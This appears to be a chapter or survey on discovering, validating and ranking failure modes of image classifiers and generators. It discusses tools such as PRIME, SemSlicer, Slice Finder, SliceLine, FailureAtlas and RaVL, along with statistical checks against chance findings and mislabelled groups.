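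A developer can use a spurious feature to choose groups of images on which to measure the network's accuracy. For the graffiti feature, these are clean freight cars, which the network may miss, and graffiti on walls or other vehicles, which it may label as freight cars. RaVL, a tool that works with image regions, includes this kind of measurement in its search.

The model often does worse on one of the two groups than on the other. The Waterbirds network does worse on waterbirds on land than on landbirds on water, although the same link between background and label caused both failures. The training set had fewer than a third as many waterbirds on land, which may be part of the reason.

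Searching a model's features for ones that don't belong to the class can reveal a shortcut before an error exposes it. But this search would miss failure modes caused only by rarity or wrong labels, because they involve no spurious feature. It therefore complements a search through errors but can't replace it.

To confirm that graffiti causes failures, a developer would need pictures of clean freight cars and of graffiti without a train. If the test set has the same correlation as the training set, it will contain few of either.

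## Checking that a described failure mode is real

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on a class of photos, and also 90% accurate on the 200 of them that show snow. The 20 snowy photos it gets wrong may form a coherent cluster that everyone describes as "photos taken in snow". Snow is not a weakness of the model, but finding that out requires also looking at the 180 snowy photos it gets right.

Acting on a wrong description can be expensive. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that collects extra road footage in snowy regions, or delays a launch there, because of a weakness the model doesn't have. The extra training can also make the model worse on other groups.

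### What people conclude from clusters

Johnson and colleagues tested in 2023 how often people's descriptions of failure modes are right. In earlier studies, including the one that introduced Barlow, people described clusters, but no one checked whether the model did badly on the groups they described.

The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and planted no failures in it. For each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four clusters from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, two methods that group images by a mix of appearance and error. As a baseline, they added four random sets per object, drawn from images in which the network had missed that object. This gave 60 clusters.

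Fifteen computer science students looked at 12 clusters each, and three students looked at each cluster. They saw the cluster's 20 most typical images, with the errors outlined in red. They wrote one description that matched as many of the 20 images as possible and marked the ones it matched. They did not know which method had produced the cluster.

The researchers then checked the 180 descriptions, or hypotheses. For each one, they had CLIP rank the images of the class it concerned by similarity to the description, went through the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that fitted. They found fewer than 15 fitting images for 44 hypotheses, which left 136. They compared the network's accuracy on the fitting images with its accuracy on the 100 images closest to a plain description such as "a photo of broccoli". A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower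 on the images that fitted it.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses (51%) were correct. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0007, compared with 0.38 for PlaneSpot. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.) Domino's advantage remained significant when the researchers set the threshold anywhere from 10 to 40 points. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these p-values suggest, because the test treats the hypotheses as independent although three people described each cluster.

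The tools' clusters were easier to describe than random errors, and more of their images fitted the description. But the number of fitting images did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Its rank correlation with the accuracy gap was 0.08 (p = 0.47). Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two tools. With only about 85 hypotheses, a correlation of up to about 0.3 is still possible, but even that would make the number of fitting images a weak predictor.

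Johnson and colleagues think this happens because a tool that looks for errors tends to pick the failing members of a group and leave out the rest, as in the snow example. Tools that tag the images first largely avoid this problem.

The viewers also disagreed about what the clusters showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the tools' clusters, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza, even though two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. For 30% of the clusters, all three descriptions were different. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs that at least one of them had matched. So a developer who asks one colleague to describe a cluster gets one of several plausible hypotheses, and should probably ask more people and test each answer.

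### How far the study carries

The participants were students who knew machine learning. A radiologist looking at X-rays or a traffic engineer looking at road scenes might describe clusters better. The study also used only one dataset, five object classes and 20 clusters per method.

The way the researchers found matching images mattered even more. CLIP prefers clear, typical views of an object. The network recognised 88% of the broccoli in CLIP's top 100 images but only 58% of the broccoli in the whole class. That is why the main analysis compares two samples that CLIP picked. Johnson and colleagues also tried two other methods:

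| Comparison | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's sample for the description against its sample for the class | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| CLIP's sample for the description against the whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Images that fit the description better than the class name, against the whole class | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The method in the last row looks for images that are closer to, for instance, "giraffe with zebras" than to "giraffe". In a trial with five descriptions, 75% of the images it retrieved fitted their descriptions, compared with 48% for the main method. But the network got only 30% of these fitting images right, compared with 47% of the fitting images that the main method found. The network and the descriptions were the same, so changing the retrieval method alone moved accuracy by 17 points, almost as much as the 20-point threshold.

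The study's percentages are therefore rough, but the three conditions ranked in the same order under every method, and coherence never predicted correctness. The paper also defines the matching images as a subset of those the tools had searched, so they may include some of the cluster's own errors. That would make hypotheses look more accurate than they are.

This still appears to be the only controlled comparison of how often people draw correct conclusions from such clusters. Newer work has mostly followed its recommendations instead of repeating the comparison. Yan and colleagues, for example, built VISLIX so that users can define their own group, by typing a description or selecting images, and see the detector's precision and recall on it. In 2026, Konforti and colleagues still scored tools by how homogeneous their clusters are, because they consider small, pure clusters more useful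 for repair. They measure homogeneity against failure modes known in advance.

In many newer tools, a vision-language model writes the descriptions. It may word them better than the students did, but if it is given only the errors, it cannot take into account the 180 snowy photos that the tested model got right.

### Collecting the whole group

The most direct check is to find all the images that fit a description and measure accuracy on them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong et al., 2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool that does this for text. The user types a phrase such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question about each text. A strong language model answers the question for eight varied examples. A smaller, cheaper model then uses the question and the answered examples to label every text in the dataset.

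Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members they already knew, such as comments that mention a particular religion. Its labels had an average F1 of 0.72, or 0.76 when a person helped word the question. Despite the labelling errors, it identified all seven groups on which the models under test did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm. Labelling 6,000 comments took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

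SemSlicer produced a false alarm in a test of hate-speech detection. The classifier was 70.6% accurate on texts about gay people and 69.4% accurate overall, so it was not weak on this group. But on the texts that SemSlicer put in the group, its accuracy was 63.8%. If the labelling mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, they would have mixed in other texts but left the group's accuracy close to the overall figure. SemSlicer probably mislabelled texts on which the classifier was unusually accurate or inaccurate.

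Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, label whole groups of images and correct for wrong labels. They start from attributes that matter to safety experts, such as a pedestrian's age or clothing colour, and use CLIP to assign a value to each image. If the labelling mistakes are independent of the model's mistakes, the true error rate of a group is

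e = (e₁ · q − e₀ · (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1).

Here e₁ is the model's error rate on the images that CLIP tagged with the attribute, and e₀ is its error rate on the rest. The number *p* is the share of tagged images that really have the attribute, and *q* is the share of untagged images that really lack it.

Suppose CLIP tags photos as snowy, with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.95, and the model's error rate is 26% on the tagged photos and 11% on the others. The formula gives an error rate of (0.26 × 0.95 − 0.11 × 0.2) / 0.75 = 30% on photos that are really snowy, and the corresponding rate for the rest is 10%. The true gap is therefore 20 points, although the measured gap is only 15, so wrong tags of this kind hide weaknesses. The denominator approaches 0 as the tags become uninformative, so the estimate is unreliable when the denominator is small.

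Someone has to label a sample by hand to estimate *p* and *q*. Gannamaneni and colleagues also found in their experiments that the independence assumption can fail. For example, a dark or half-hidden pedestrian may confuse both CLIP and the detector. The researchers derive extra terms for this case, but estimating them takes extensive human labelling.

*GH-ESD* keeps a sentence describing a failure mode if the detector's errors become more common as objects fit the sentence better. A vision-language model grades the fit from 0 to 1, and the test uses only objects graded above 0.5. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend. Compared with a threshold on the error rate, this rule improved F1 against known failure modes by 3.7% on average.

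The trend test has two weaknesses. If a detector misses 60% of the objects in a group no matter how well they fit the description, the trend is flat and the tool may discard a real failure mode. The tool also calculates the slope in many sliding windows, some with as few as five objects, and uses the steepest, which can easily be steep by chance. A variant that uses rank correlation and a significance test did about as well (an F1 of 0.78 against 0.77) and has a clearer guard against chance.

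### How often luck looks like a weakness

The more groups a tool tries, the more likely it is that one will look like a failure mode by chance. PRIME's tag combinations produce about 4.1 million candidate groups per class before it removes those that are too small.

Consider a class with 86% accuracy and a group of 30 images that is no harder than the rest. On average, the model gets 4.2 of the 30 wrong. For accuracy to be at least 10 points below the class average, it has to get 8 or more wrong. The probability of this is

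Σₖ₌₈³⁰ C(30, k) · 0.14ᵏ · 0.86³⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 5.0%,

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 30. For a drop of 30 points, the model has to get 14 or more wrong, which happens about once in 57,000 groups.

| Harmless group of | Drop of at least 10 points | Drop of at least 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 images | 5.0% | 0.0017% |
| 100 images | 0.5% | practically never |

If all 4.1 million candidates had 30 images each, luck would produce a 10-point drop in about 200,000 of them and a 30-point drop in about 70. Far fewer candidates have that many images, since a class in Living17, PRIME's main dataset, has about 5,200 images. If 10,000 combinations per class had enough images, luck would produce about 500 drops of 10 points in each class, but only about three drops of 30 points across all 17 classes. PRIME reported 132 failure modes with its 30-point threshold, so chance probably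 explains few of them.

Apparent failures are more likely to be due to chance when the groups and the required drops in accuracy are smaller. HiBug2 accepts groups of ten images and a drop of 20 points. With an overall accuracy of 78%, about one in twenty harmless groups of that size would qualify by chance. This may partly explain the thousands of failing combinations it reports.

One solution is to demand stronger evidence when there are more candidates. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes a way to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the groups that a method flags. With a limit of 10%, about nine in ten flagged groups should be real. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

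1. Calculate a p-value for each of the *m* groups and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most (k/m) · α, where α is the chosen limit.
3. Flag the first *k* groups.

With 10,000 candidates and a limit of 5%, the *k*-th smallest p-value can be at most *k* × 0.000005. A group of 30 with a 30-point drop passes if at least three other candidates have p-values as low as its own. A group with a 10-point drop would pass only if nearly all 10,000 candidates had p-values as low as its own.

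The other solution is to search one set of images and test the results on another. The second set played no part in choosing the groups, so the test has to correct only for the number of groups on the shortlist. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) combines the two solutions for tabular data such as census records. It compares each shortlisted group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance from the second set, then applies a stricter version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that remains valid when groups overlap, as tag combinations do.

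On five datasets, they ran a plain search that ranked groups by how far the model's AUC fell below its overall value, and kept the top five from each dataset. Only 1 of these 25 groups passed the test on new data. The groups contained between 22 and 29 people on average, barely above the minimum of 20, because extreme results are most common in small groups.

When Siegl and colleagues changed the ranking to favour larger and more balanced groups, between 22 and 99 of the top 100 groups passed the test on the four larger datasets. None passed on the smallest, which has 690 records. These datasets are tables without images, but a set of tagged images is also a table, so the same test should work for PRIME or HiBug2.

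Splitting the data makes rare groups even smaller. An even split of the 44 held-out waterbirds on land would leave 22 for the search and 22 for the test. With 22 images and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 9 points, so the test could easily miss a moderate weakness.

### PRIME on unseen images

Rezaei and colleagues tested PRIME's failure modes on images they kept out of the search. They tagged the new images in the same way and, for each failure mode, collected those with all the tags in its description. On Living17, about 86% of the 132 failure modes had a drop of at least 25 points on the new images. On the celebrity portraits, where they required at least 50 images per group, about 79% had a drop of at least 20 points.

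Chance can't explain these results. If a model has 86% accuracy on a class, a group of 30 images that is no harder than the class as a whole would show a drop of 25 points or more about 0.04% of the time. Even if the new groups had only ten images each, chance would produce such a drop in about 5 of the 132 groups, but over 100 showed one.

The search required an accuracy drop of at least 30 points, but the failure modes with three tags in Living17 had an average drop of 26.8 points on new images. Some shrinkage is normal after a search. A group whose true drop is close to 30 points is more likely to pass the threshold if the model happened to do worse than usual on the first set of images, so the first measurement overstates the drop on average. The drop on new images is the better estimate of how serious a failure mode is.

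Rezaei and colleagues tested Domino in a similar way, using CLIP to find new images close to each of its phrases. These new groups were easier for the model than Domino's original clusters. This is expected when a cluster contains mostly the failing part of a group, but a poor phrase would have the same effect.

Testing on new images can confirm that the classifier does poorly on a tagged group, but not that the tag describes the group correctly. In Bias-to-Text, the captioning model described misclassified landbirds as seagulls. It would presumably make the same mistake on new images, and the classifier would fail on those too, so the test would wrongly confirm a weakness on seagulls. Someone still has to look at a sample of the images to check the tag.

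### Generating images from the description

A test set that contains no freight cars without graffiti can't show whether a model recognises them, but an image generator can produce such pictures. Rezaei and colleagues used a generator to check PRIME on Living17. They left out butterflies and dogs because the classifier got almost all of them right. For each remaining class, they picked two failure modes and two "success modes", which are tag combinations on which the classifier made no mistakes.

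Rezaei and colleagues used ChatGPT to turn each set of tags into a caption, such as "a photo of a black bear cub on a tree branch". They then generated 50 images for each caption with a diffusion model fine-tuned on Living17 so that its images would resemble the dataset. They found a gap in accuracy between the images of the success modes and those of the failure modes, which they take as further support for PRIME.

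The gap is larger than a developer should expect because it was measured against combinations on which accuracy had been 100%, not against the class as a whole. Comparing the failure modes with generated images of ordinary apes or bears would be more informative, and would also help show whether the classifier has trouble with generated images in general.

The captions can also change the meaning of the tags. For apes, the tag "sky" became "a photo of an ape in the sky", although it presumably meant that some sky was visible behind the animal. Failures on images of apes in the air would not show that a classifier fails on the group PRIME found. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that language models may wrongly attach a tag to the main object, and they use captions like these only for this test.

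Gannamaneni and colleagues avoid generated images in their method because such images may differ from real ones in ways that bias the result. A low score on generated images may therefore reflect the generator's style or mistakes. Generated images are still an easy first check for a group that is missing from the test set, and a poor result on them is a reason to collect real photographs of that group.

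## Ranking failure modes by the damage they do

A tool can find far more failure modes than a team has time to fix. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for things an image generator can't draw. It combines 758 objects with up to two of 437 attributes and has the generator draw each combination 25 times. A vision-language model answers multiple-choice questions about the pictures, and a combination counts as a failure mode if fewer than 80% of the answers match the request. The tool listed 247,430 failure modes for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, and 439,942 for SDXL Turbo. At one minute per entry, reading the shorter list would take about two years of full-time work.

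The entries differ greatly in importance. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, 162 of them are objects with no attribute, while others are as specific as a dusty chopstick. FailureAtlas shortens the list by skipping any combination that contains a shorter one that has already failed. It also trains a small network to predict which combinations will fail and tests those first, which roughly doubled the speed of discovery. This order depends only on how likely the generator is to fail, not on how often people request the combination.

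Some entries are probably mistakes by the judge, a vision-language model. It agreed with people on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes, so even a perfect generator could score close to the 80% threshold on attributes.

### Four scores

Let S be a group with n_S held-out images, e_S the model's error rate on it, and e_rest the error rate on all other held-out images. There are four natural ways to score the group:

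- Gap in error rate: e_S − e_rest
- Number of errors: n_S · e_S
- Excess errors: n_S · (e_S − e_rest)
- Expected cost: f_S · e_S · h_S

In the last formula, f_S is the share of images in deployment that belong to the group, and h_S is the average harm of one error on the group. The result is the harm from errors on the group per image processed.

Ranking groups by the performance gap between each group and the rest of the data ignores group size, so a tiny group can come first. Ranking by the number of errors favors very common groups, which collect many errors even if the model does well on them. Excess errors account for both the gap and the group's size. They estimate how many errors would disappear if the model did as well on the group as it does elsewhere, which is a rough ceiling on what a repair could achieve.

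The ordinary network in Konforti and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment shows how much the choice matters. The error counts below are calculated from its accuracies and rounded to whole images.

| Group | Errors | Error rate | Gap to the rest | Excess errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 11 of 44 | 25.0% | +23.0 points | 10.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 26 of 155 | 16.8% | +15.2 points | 23.5 |
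| Waterbirds on water | 30 of 775 | 3.9% | +2.1 points | 15.9 |
| Landbirds on land | 16 of 2,722 | 0.6% | −6.3 points | −171 |

Waterbirds on land rank first by error rate and by gap, waterbirds on water by number of errors, and landbirds on water by excess errors. A developer who had time to fix only one group would therefore choose differently depending on the score.

Waterbirds on water rank second in the last column partly because of what they are compared with. The "rest" is mostly landbirds on land, which are very easy to classify, so any other group looks bad beside them. If we compare each group with the average of its own class instead, waterbirds on water fall to −8.8 excess errors and waterbirds on land get 8.8. Landbirds on water still rank first, with 23.7.

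### When the groups are equally common

These counts all depend on the lopsided mix of images in the held-out set. The official validation set breaks the link between bird and background, but neither mix necessarily resembles that of the images a model is used on. Suppose all four groups were equally common and the error rate within each stayed the same.

| Group | Errors per 1,000 images, held-out mix | Errors per 1,000 images, equal mix | Excess errors per 1,000, equal mix |
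|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 3.0 | 62.5 | 44.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 7.0 | 41.9 | 17.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 8.1 | 9.7 | −25.6 |
| Landbirds on land | 4.3 | 1.5 | −36.6 |

Waterbirds on land now rank first on every score, and the network's overall error rate rises from 2.2% to 11.6%. Even without an equal mix, waterbirds on land cause more errors than landbirds on water once they are about two thirds as common (16.8 / 25.0 = 0.67). In the held-out set they are only 28% as common.

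The rates are also uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples, gives an interval of 14.6% to 39.4% for waterbirds on land and 11.7% to 23.4% for landbirds on water. These intervals overlap, which doesn't prove that the rates are the same, but a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.22, so these data don't establish which group is harder.

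The order by number of errors is more certain for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. With the held-out mix fixed, their intervals correspond to 6 to 17 errors and 18 to 36 errors, which don't overlap. But landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, with 26 and 30 errors, are too close to rank.

### Slice Finder and SliceLine

The first tools to rank failure modes automatically worked on tables of data, such as census records, but their scores also apply to tagged images. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced Slice Finder, which measures a group's weakness by its effect size:

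φ = √2 · (ψ_S − ψ_rest) / √(σ_S² + σ_rest²)

Here ψ is the average loss and σ² is the variance of the losses of individual examples. φ is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, a φ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

In their example, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss is higher for people in professional jobs (0.45) than for men (0.41), but the effect size is larger for men (0.28 against 0.18). Men are compared with women, whose average loss is only 0.22. Professionals are compared with people in all other jobs, and many of those people are men, who make up two thirds of the data, so the gap for professionals is smaller.

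Slice Finder keeps only groups whose effect size reaches a threshold T and that pass a significance test. It lists those with the fewest conditions first, breaking ties by size (larger first) and then by effect size. It drops any group if a broader one, defined by some of the same conditions, already qualifies. Chung and colleagues considered a weighted sum of size and loss but thought users would find it hard to tune, because it isn't clear how much size should count against loss. Instead, users adjust T with a slider.

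Changing T with the slider can replace every group on the list. On Waterbirds, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, φ is 0.72 for waterbirds on land and 0.54 for landbirds on water. At T = 0.3, Slice Finder would list both, with landbirds on water first because there are more of them. At T = 0.2, the broad groups "water background" (0.28) and "waterbird" (just over 0.20) also qualify. The rule against narrower groups would then remove both real failure modes and leave only the two broad groups.

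Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, criticise this rule because it can hide the groups with the largest errors. They prefer the weighted score that Chung and colleagues had rejected:

score = α · (e_S / e_all − 1) − (1 − α) · (N / n_S − 1)

N is the number of images, e_all is the overall error rate, and α sets how much errors count against size. The first bracket grows as the group's error rate rises above the average, and the second penalises small groups. SliceLine returns the groups with the highest positive scores among those that contain at least 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is more. A subgroup can't have more members or more total error than the group that contains it, so SliceLine speeds up the search by calculating the highest score any subgroup could reach and skipping those that can't score high enough. It is still guaranteed to find the top groups, whereas Slice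 Finder's shortcuts may miss some.

At α = 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as balanced and their algorithm lists as the default, SliceLine would return an empty list because no group can score above 0. If *q* is the share of all errors that fall in S, the score at this setting simplifies to ½ · (N / n_S) · (q − 1), and *q* is at most 1. Useful values of α are much closer to 1.

Even there, small changes matter. These are the scores of the Waterbirds groups at two settings:

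| Group | α = 0.90 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The two rare groups swap ranks at α ≈ 0.94. A developer has no obvious reason to choose 0.93 over 0.95, which supports Chung and colleagues' concern about tuning. Expected cost also combines size and error rate, but its weights are real-world quantities that a developer can estimate.

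### Thresholds, leaves and clusters

PRIME filters its tag combinations by group size and drop in accuracy but doesn't rank them. Rezaei and colleagues found that stricter thresholds give fewer failure modes, and that these generalize better to new images. If a group of 30 images and a group of 300 have the same drop and both pass the filter, PRIME doesn't distinguish between them.

Barlow, the decision-tree tool from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, gives each leaf an importance value and shows the user the leaf with the highest one. It also reports the leaf's error rate and its error coverage, which is the share of all errors that the leaf contains. Coverage prevents a leaf with three images and three errors from looking important. On Waterbirds, multiplying error rate by coverage gives 0.053 for landbirds on water, 0.033 for waterbirds on land and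 0.014 for waterbirds on water, so landbirds on water rank first, as they do by excess errors. The paper uses ImageNet's training set to find failures because it contains more errors than the validation set. Error rates are usually lower on training images than on new ones, so the two rankings may differ.

These scores don't work on clusters that a tool selected partly for their errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on a network that had to recognise 202,599 celebrity portraits as pictures of people, which it did with 94.4% accuracy. Domino's top cluster had 11,726 portraits and an error rate of 61.8%, so it contained about 7,250 errors, or 64% of the total. None of the seven nameable groups in their table contains more than about 4,300 errors, so the cluster would easily rank first by number of errors. But when the cluster is compared with each of the five worst nameable groups,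 only 13% to 24% of the images in either set were in both. A tool can raise such a score just by gathering more errors into one cluster, so a developer should calculate damage only for whole groups.

### How wrong tags change the order

Gannamaneni and colleagues also applied SliceLine to these portraits, with attributes tagged by CLIP. They compared the resulting ranking with the true one from CelebA's own labels. After they corrected for wrong tags, the top seven groups were all people in hats who shared another attribute. The network often labeled these portraits "artifact", so it seems to have treated the hat as the main object.

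| People in hats who are | Rank with CLIP's tags | Rank after correction | True rank | Error rate with CLIP's tags | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2 | 3 | 1 | 38% | 69% |
| Without a beard | 6 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 51% |
| Young | 4 | 4 | 3 | 34% | 50% |
| Not smiling | 3 | 2 | 9 | 36% | 45% |

With the uncorrected tags, error rates for the seven groups ranged from 32% to 38%, close enough that small variations could change the ranking. The true rates ranged from 44% to 69%. Group sizes were wrong too, with CLIP putting 7,393 portraits in the group of women in hats, about 2.5 times the true 2,947. Pale people in hats ranked first, although CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin.

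With CLIP's raw tags, the top seven groups contained five of the true top six. The correction removed the pale group as unreliable, and the corrected top seven contained all six, though still in the wrong order. The largest error was in the group of people who aren't smiling. Wrong tags seem to harm the ranking more than the search, at least in this case.

Better tags wouldn't stop the list from having seven entries for what is probably one problem. The entries' images overlap heavily, so adding up their errors would count many of those errors more than once. Slice Finder's rule against narrower groups would help, because it would replace the seven with "wearing a hat" if that group qualified on its own. After fixing the model's errors on a group, a developer can also remove that group's images and rank the rest again.

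### RaVL

*RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) ranks parts of images instead of groups of images. It is for vision-language models fine-tuned on a specialized dataset. Such a model classifies an image by choosing the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's. In the paper's main example, most butterflies in the dataset appear with flowers, so the model learns to associate flowers with the word "butterfly". It then does badly on butterflies without flowers and on other animals with flowers.

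RaVL needs labelled images, but the labels don't have to mark flowers. It cuts each image into regions, either equal squares or boxes proposed by another network. It embeds each region with the model under study and scores how well the region matches each class name. Then it clusters the regions. It tries cluster counts from two to five times the number of classes and keeps the one that separates the regions best. One cluster might contain mostly flowers and another mostly leaves.

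The next step asks whether a cluster causes mistakes. For each class, RaVL compares the accuracy on images with a region in the cluster (p_in) and on images without one (p_out). It takes the misclassified images from classes where p_in is lower, and in each one finds the region that best matches the wrong answer. The cluster's influence score is the share of these images in which that region belongs to the cluster:

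H = (misclassified images whose most misleading region is in the cluster) / (all such misclassified images)

RaVL calculates H for each class and keeps the highest value. Suppose the model mistakes 20 photographs of bees for butterflies, and all 20 show both flowers and leaves. If the most butterfly-like region is a flower in 14 of them and a leaf in two, the flower cluster scores 0.70 and the leaf cluster scores 0.10. RaVL drops all clusters that score below 0.25, so it discards the leaf cluster even though accuracy is low on the images that contain leaves.

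It ranks the remaining clusters by a weighted performance gap. For class *y*,

G_y = w_y · (p_in − p_out), where w_y = 2 · min(n_in, n_out) / (n_in + n_out).

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of images with and without the feature. The weight is 1 when half the images have the feature and approaches 0 when almost all or almost none do. The final score is the sum of the absolute values of G_y over the classes.

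Suppose there are 100 pictures of bees, 40 of them with flowers, and the model recognises 60% of the bees with flowers and 90% of the others. The accuracy gap is 0.30 and the weight is 0.8, so flowers score 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. A fence appears in only two of the pictures, and the model gets both wrong but recognises 80% of the rest. The unweighted gap of 0.80 would rank the fence far above flowers, but its weight of 0.04 reduces its score to 0.032.

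The weighted gap is closely related to excess errors. When fewer than half the images in a class have the feature, G_y is twice the number of images with the feature, times the accuracy gap, divided by the size of the class. On Waterbirds, a cluster of water regions would get 0.017 from landbirds and 0.023 from waterbirds, or 0.040 in total. Because RaVL divides by class size, each excess error counts for more in a smaller class. Landbirds therefore contribute less even though they have more excess errors, since there are 3.5 times as many of them. If each class had equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, the total would be 0.37, so the cluster's rank depends heavily on the mix of test images.

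### How well RaVL's order works

Varma and colleagues planted correlations to test whether the top cluster was the right one. Some were artificial, such as a red rectangle that appeared mostly on images of the digit nine, and others linked two things in everyday photographs, such as people and couches. They trained models on 620 such datasets, three times each, and kept only the cases where the model had clearly learned the correlation, meaning it lost at least 10 points of accuracy in both directions in all three runs. Repeating this with two versions of CLIP left 654 tests.

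They then measured precision at 10 for each tool's top cluster, counting regions instead of images. RaVL averaged 61.8%, random order scored 21.2%, and Domino, GEORGE and the method of Jain and colleagues scored between 17% and 20%. RaVL's reported 191% improvement over the closest baseline is therefore an improvement over random order. In the 168 tests where the correlation lowered performance by at least 40 points, RaVL reached 91.1%, and the next-best method, which compares accuracy with and without each feature, reached 42.0%.

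The comparison isn't quite fair to the competing tools, most of which were designed for whole images. The researchers also gave all the tools the correct outlines of objects in the photographs, which a developer would have to estimate. They sampled the test images so that the feature and the class were unrelated. In a test set as lopsided as Konforti and colleagues', the weights would be much smaller.

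A more informative test kept RaVL's clusters and changed only how it ordered them. It used the photographs and one version of CLIP. The columns show the minimum number of points by which the correlation lowered accuracy.

| Order of the clusters | 10 points | 20 points | 30 points | 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap without weights | 21.2% | 30.0% | 36.2% | 55.0% |
| Weighted gap | 40.9% | 51.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
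| Weighted gap after the influence cut-off | 46.0% | 54.8% | 72.4% | 83.3% |

The weight nearly doubled precision in the first column, and the influence score added only five points. The clusters were identical and only their order changed, so this is direct evidence that a raw gap is a poor way to rank them. On ordinary photographs with weaker correlations, though, more than half of the regions at the top of RaVL's list still didn't contain the planted feature.

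Varma and colleagues also ran RaVL on 12 existing models. One version of CLIP was 48.2 points more accurate on fast-food restaurants when the photograph showed a shop sign. A medical version was 15.3 points better at recognising an enlarged heart when the X-ray showed metal clips from clothing. The clips are a plausible shortcut, but some other findings are less clear. Another model did better on restaurant patios when the photograph showed chairs, which are reasonable evidence of a patio.

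RaVL scores above zero for every model have been taken as evidence that all of them had learned spurious correlations, but they prove little because RaVL adds up absolute differences, which are rarely exactly zero. The scene test had only 50 images per class, so chance alone would produce many differences of several points. Raw scores also can't be compared between tasks, since they grow with the number of classes.

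The order also affects the repair. RaVL retrains the model to ignore the regions in the top cluster, so if the wrong cluster ranks first, the model learns to ignore the wrong feature. In the photograph tests where the top cluster was more than 80% correct, retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 31.0% to 40.8%, compared with 37.7% from showing the model more examples of the rare groups. Varma and colleagues left out the tests where the top cluster was at most 60% correct. RaVL is also unsuited to features that fill the whole picture, such as brightness. Konforti and colleagues didn't include it in their 2026 comparison, so it's unclear how it would do against newer tools.

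### Harm, use and the cost of a repair

Developers can't determine the harm of an error, the frequency of a group after deployment or the cost of a fix from held-out errors alone. The newer tools don't take these quantities as inputs, so developers have to add them. FailureAtlas orders its search by predicted failure, Gannamaneni and colleagues use error rate and size, and Konforti and colleagues rank clusters by coherence.

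Weighting errors by the harm they do can change how failure modes rank. Suppose a company uses the Waterbirds network to check whether waterbirds live on a site before building there, and a missed waterbird is five times as harmful as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, errors in the held-out set would do 150 units of harm for waterbirds on water, 55 for waterbirds on land, 26 for landbirds on water and 16 for landbirds on land. Waterbirds on land rank above landbirds on water once a miss is about 2.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. The developer doesn't need to know the exact ratio to rank these two groups if it is clearly above or below 2.4.

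SliceLine can take harm into account, because it accepts any non-negative error for each example. A developer can set the error to 5 for each missed waterbird and 1 for each false alarm without changing the rest of the algorithm. This works only if the harm depends on something in the data. In the chest-drain case, it depended on whether the patient had a drain, which wasn't in the data.

Gannamaneni and colleagues account for harm more crudely, by searching only the attributes on the experts' list. Every weakness they find therefore concerns something the experts care about. But the list doesn't weight attributes by harm, so the ranking treats a weakness on children the same as one on people in dark clothing. The search also misses any weakness outside the list.

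A group's frequency is easier to estimate than its error rate if a tagging model can recognise the group. A developer can collect unlabelled pictures from the place where the model will run and count how many show a forest. Counting waterbirds in a forest is harder, because it requires knowing which birds are waterbirds, and the classifier makes its mistakes on these pictures, so someone has to label a sample. In 1,000 pictures with the held-out mix, only about 12 would be waterbirds on land, so the estimate would be rough.

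Frequency in the training data is a poor substitute for frequency in users' requests when estimating the damage a failure does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the failures of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a sample of a million training examples and found that objects it drew badly tended to be rare in the sample. This helps to explain a failure and suggests what data to add. To estimate the damage, a developer would need to know how often users ask for the object, for instance from a log of their requests.

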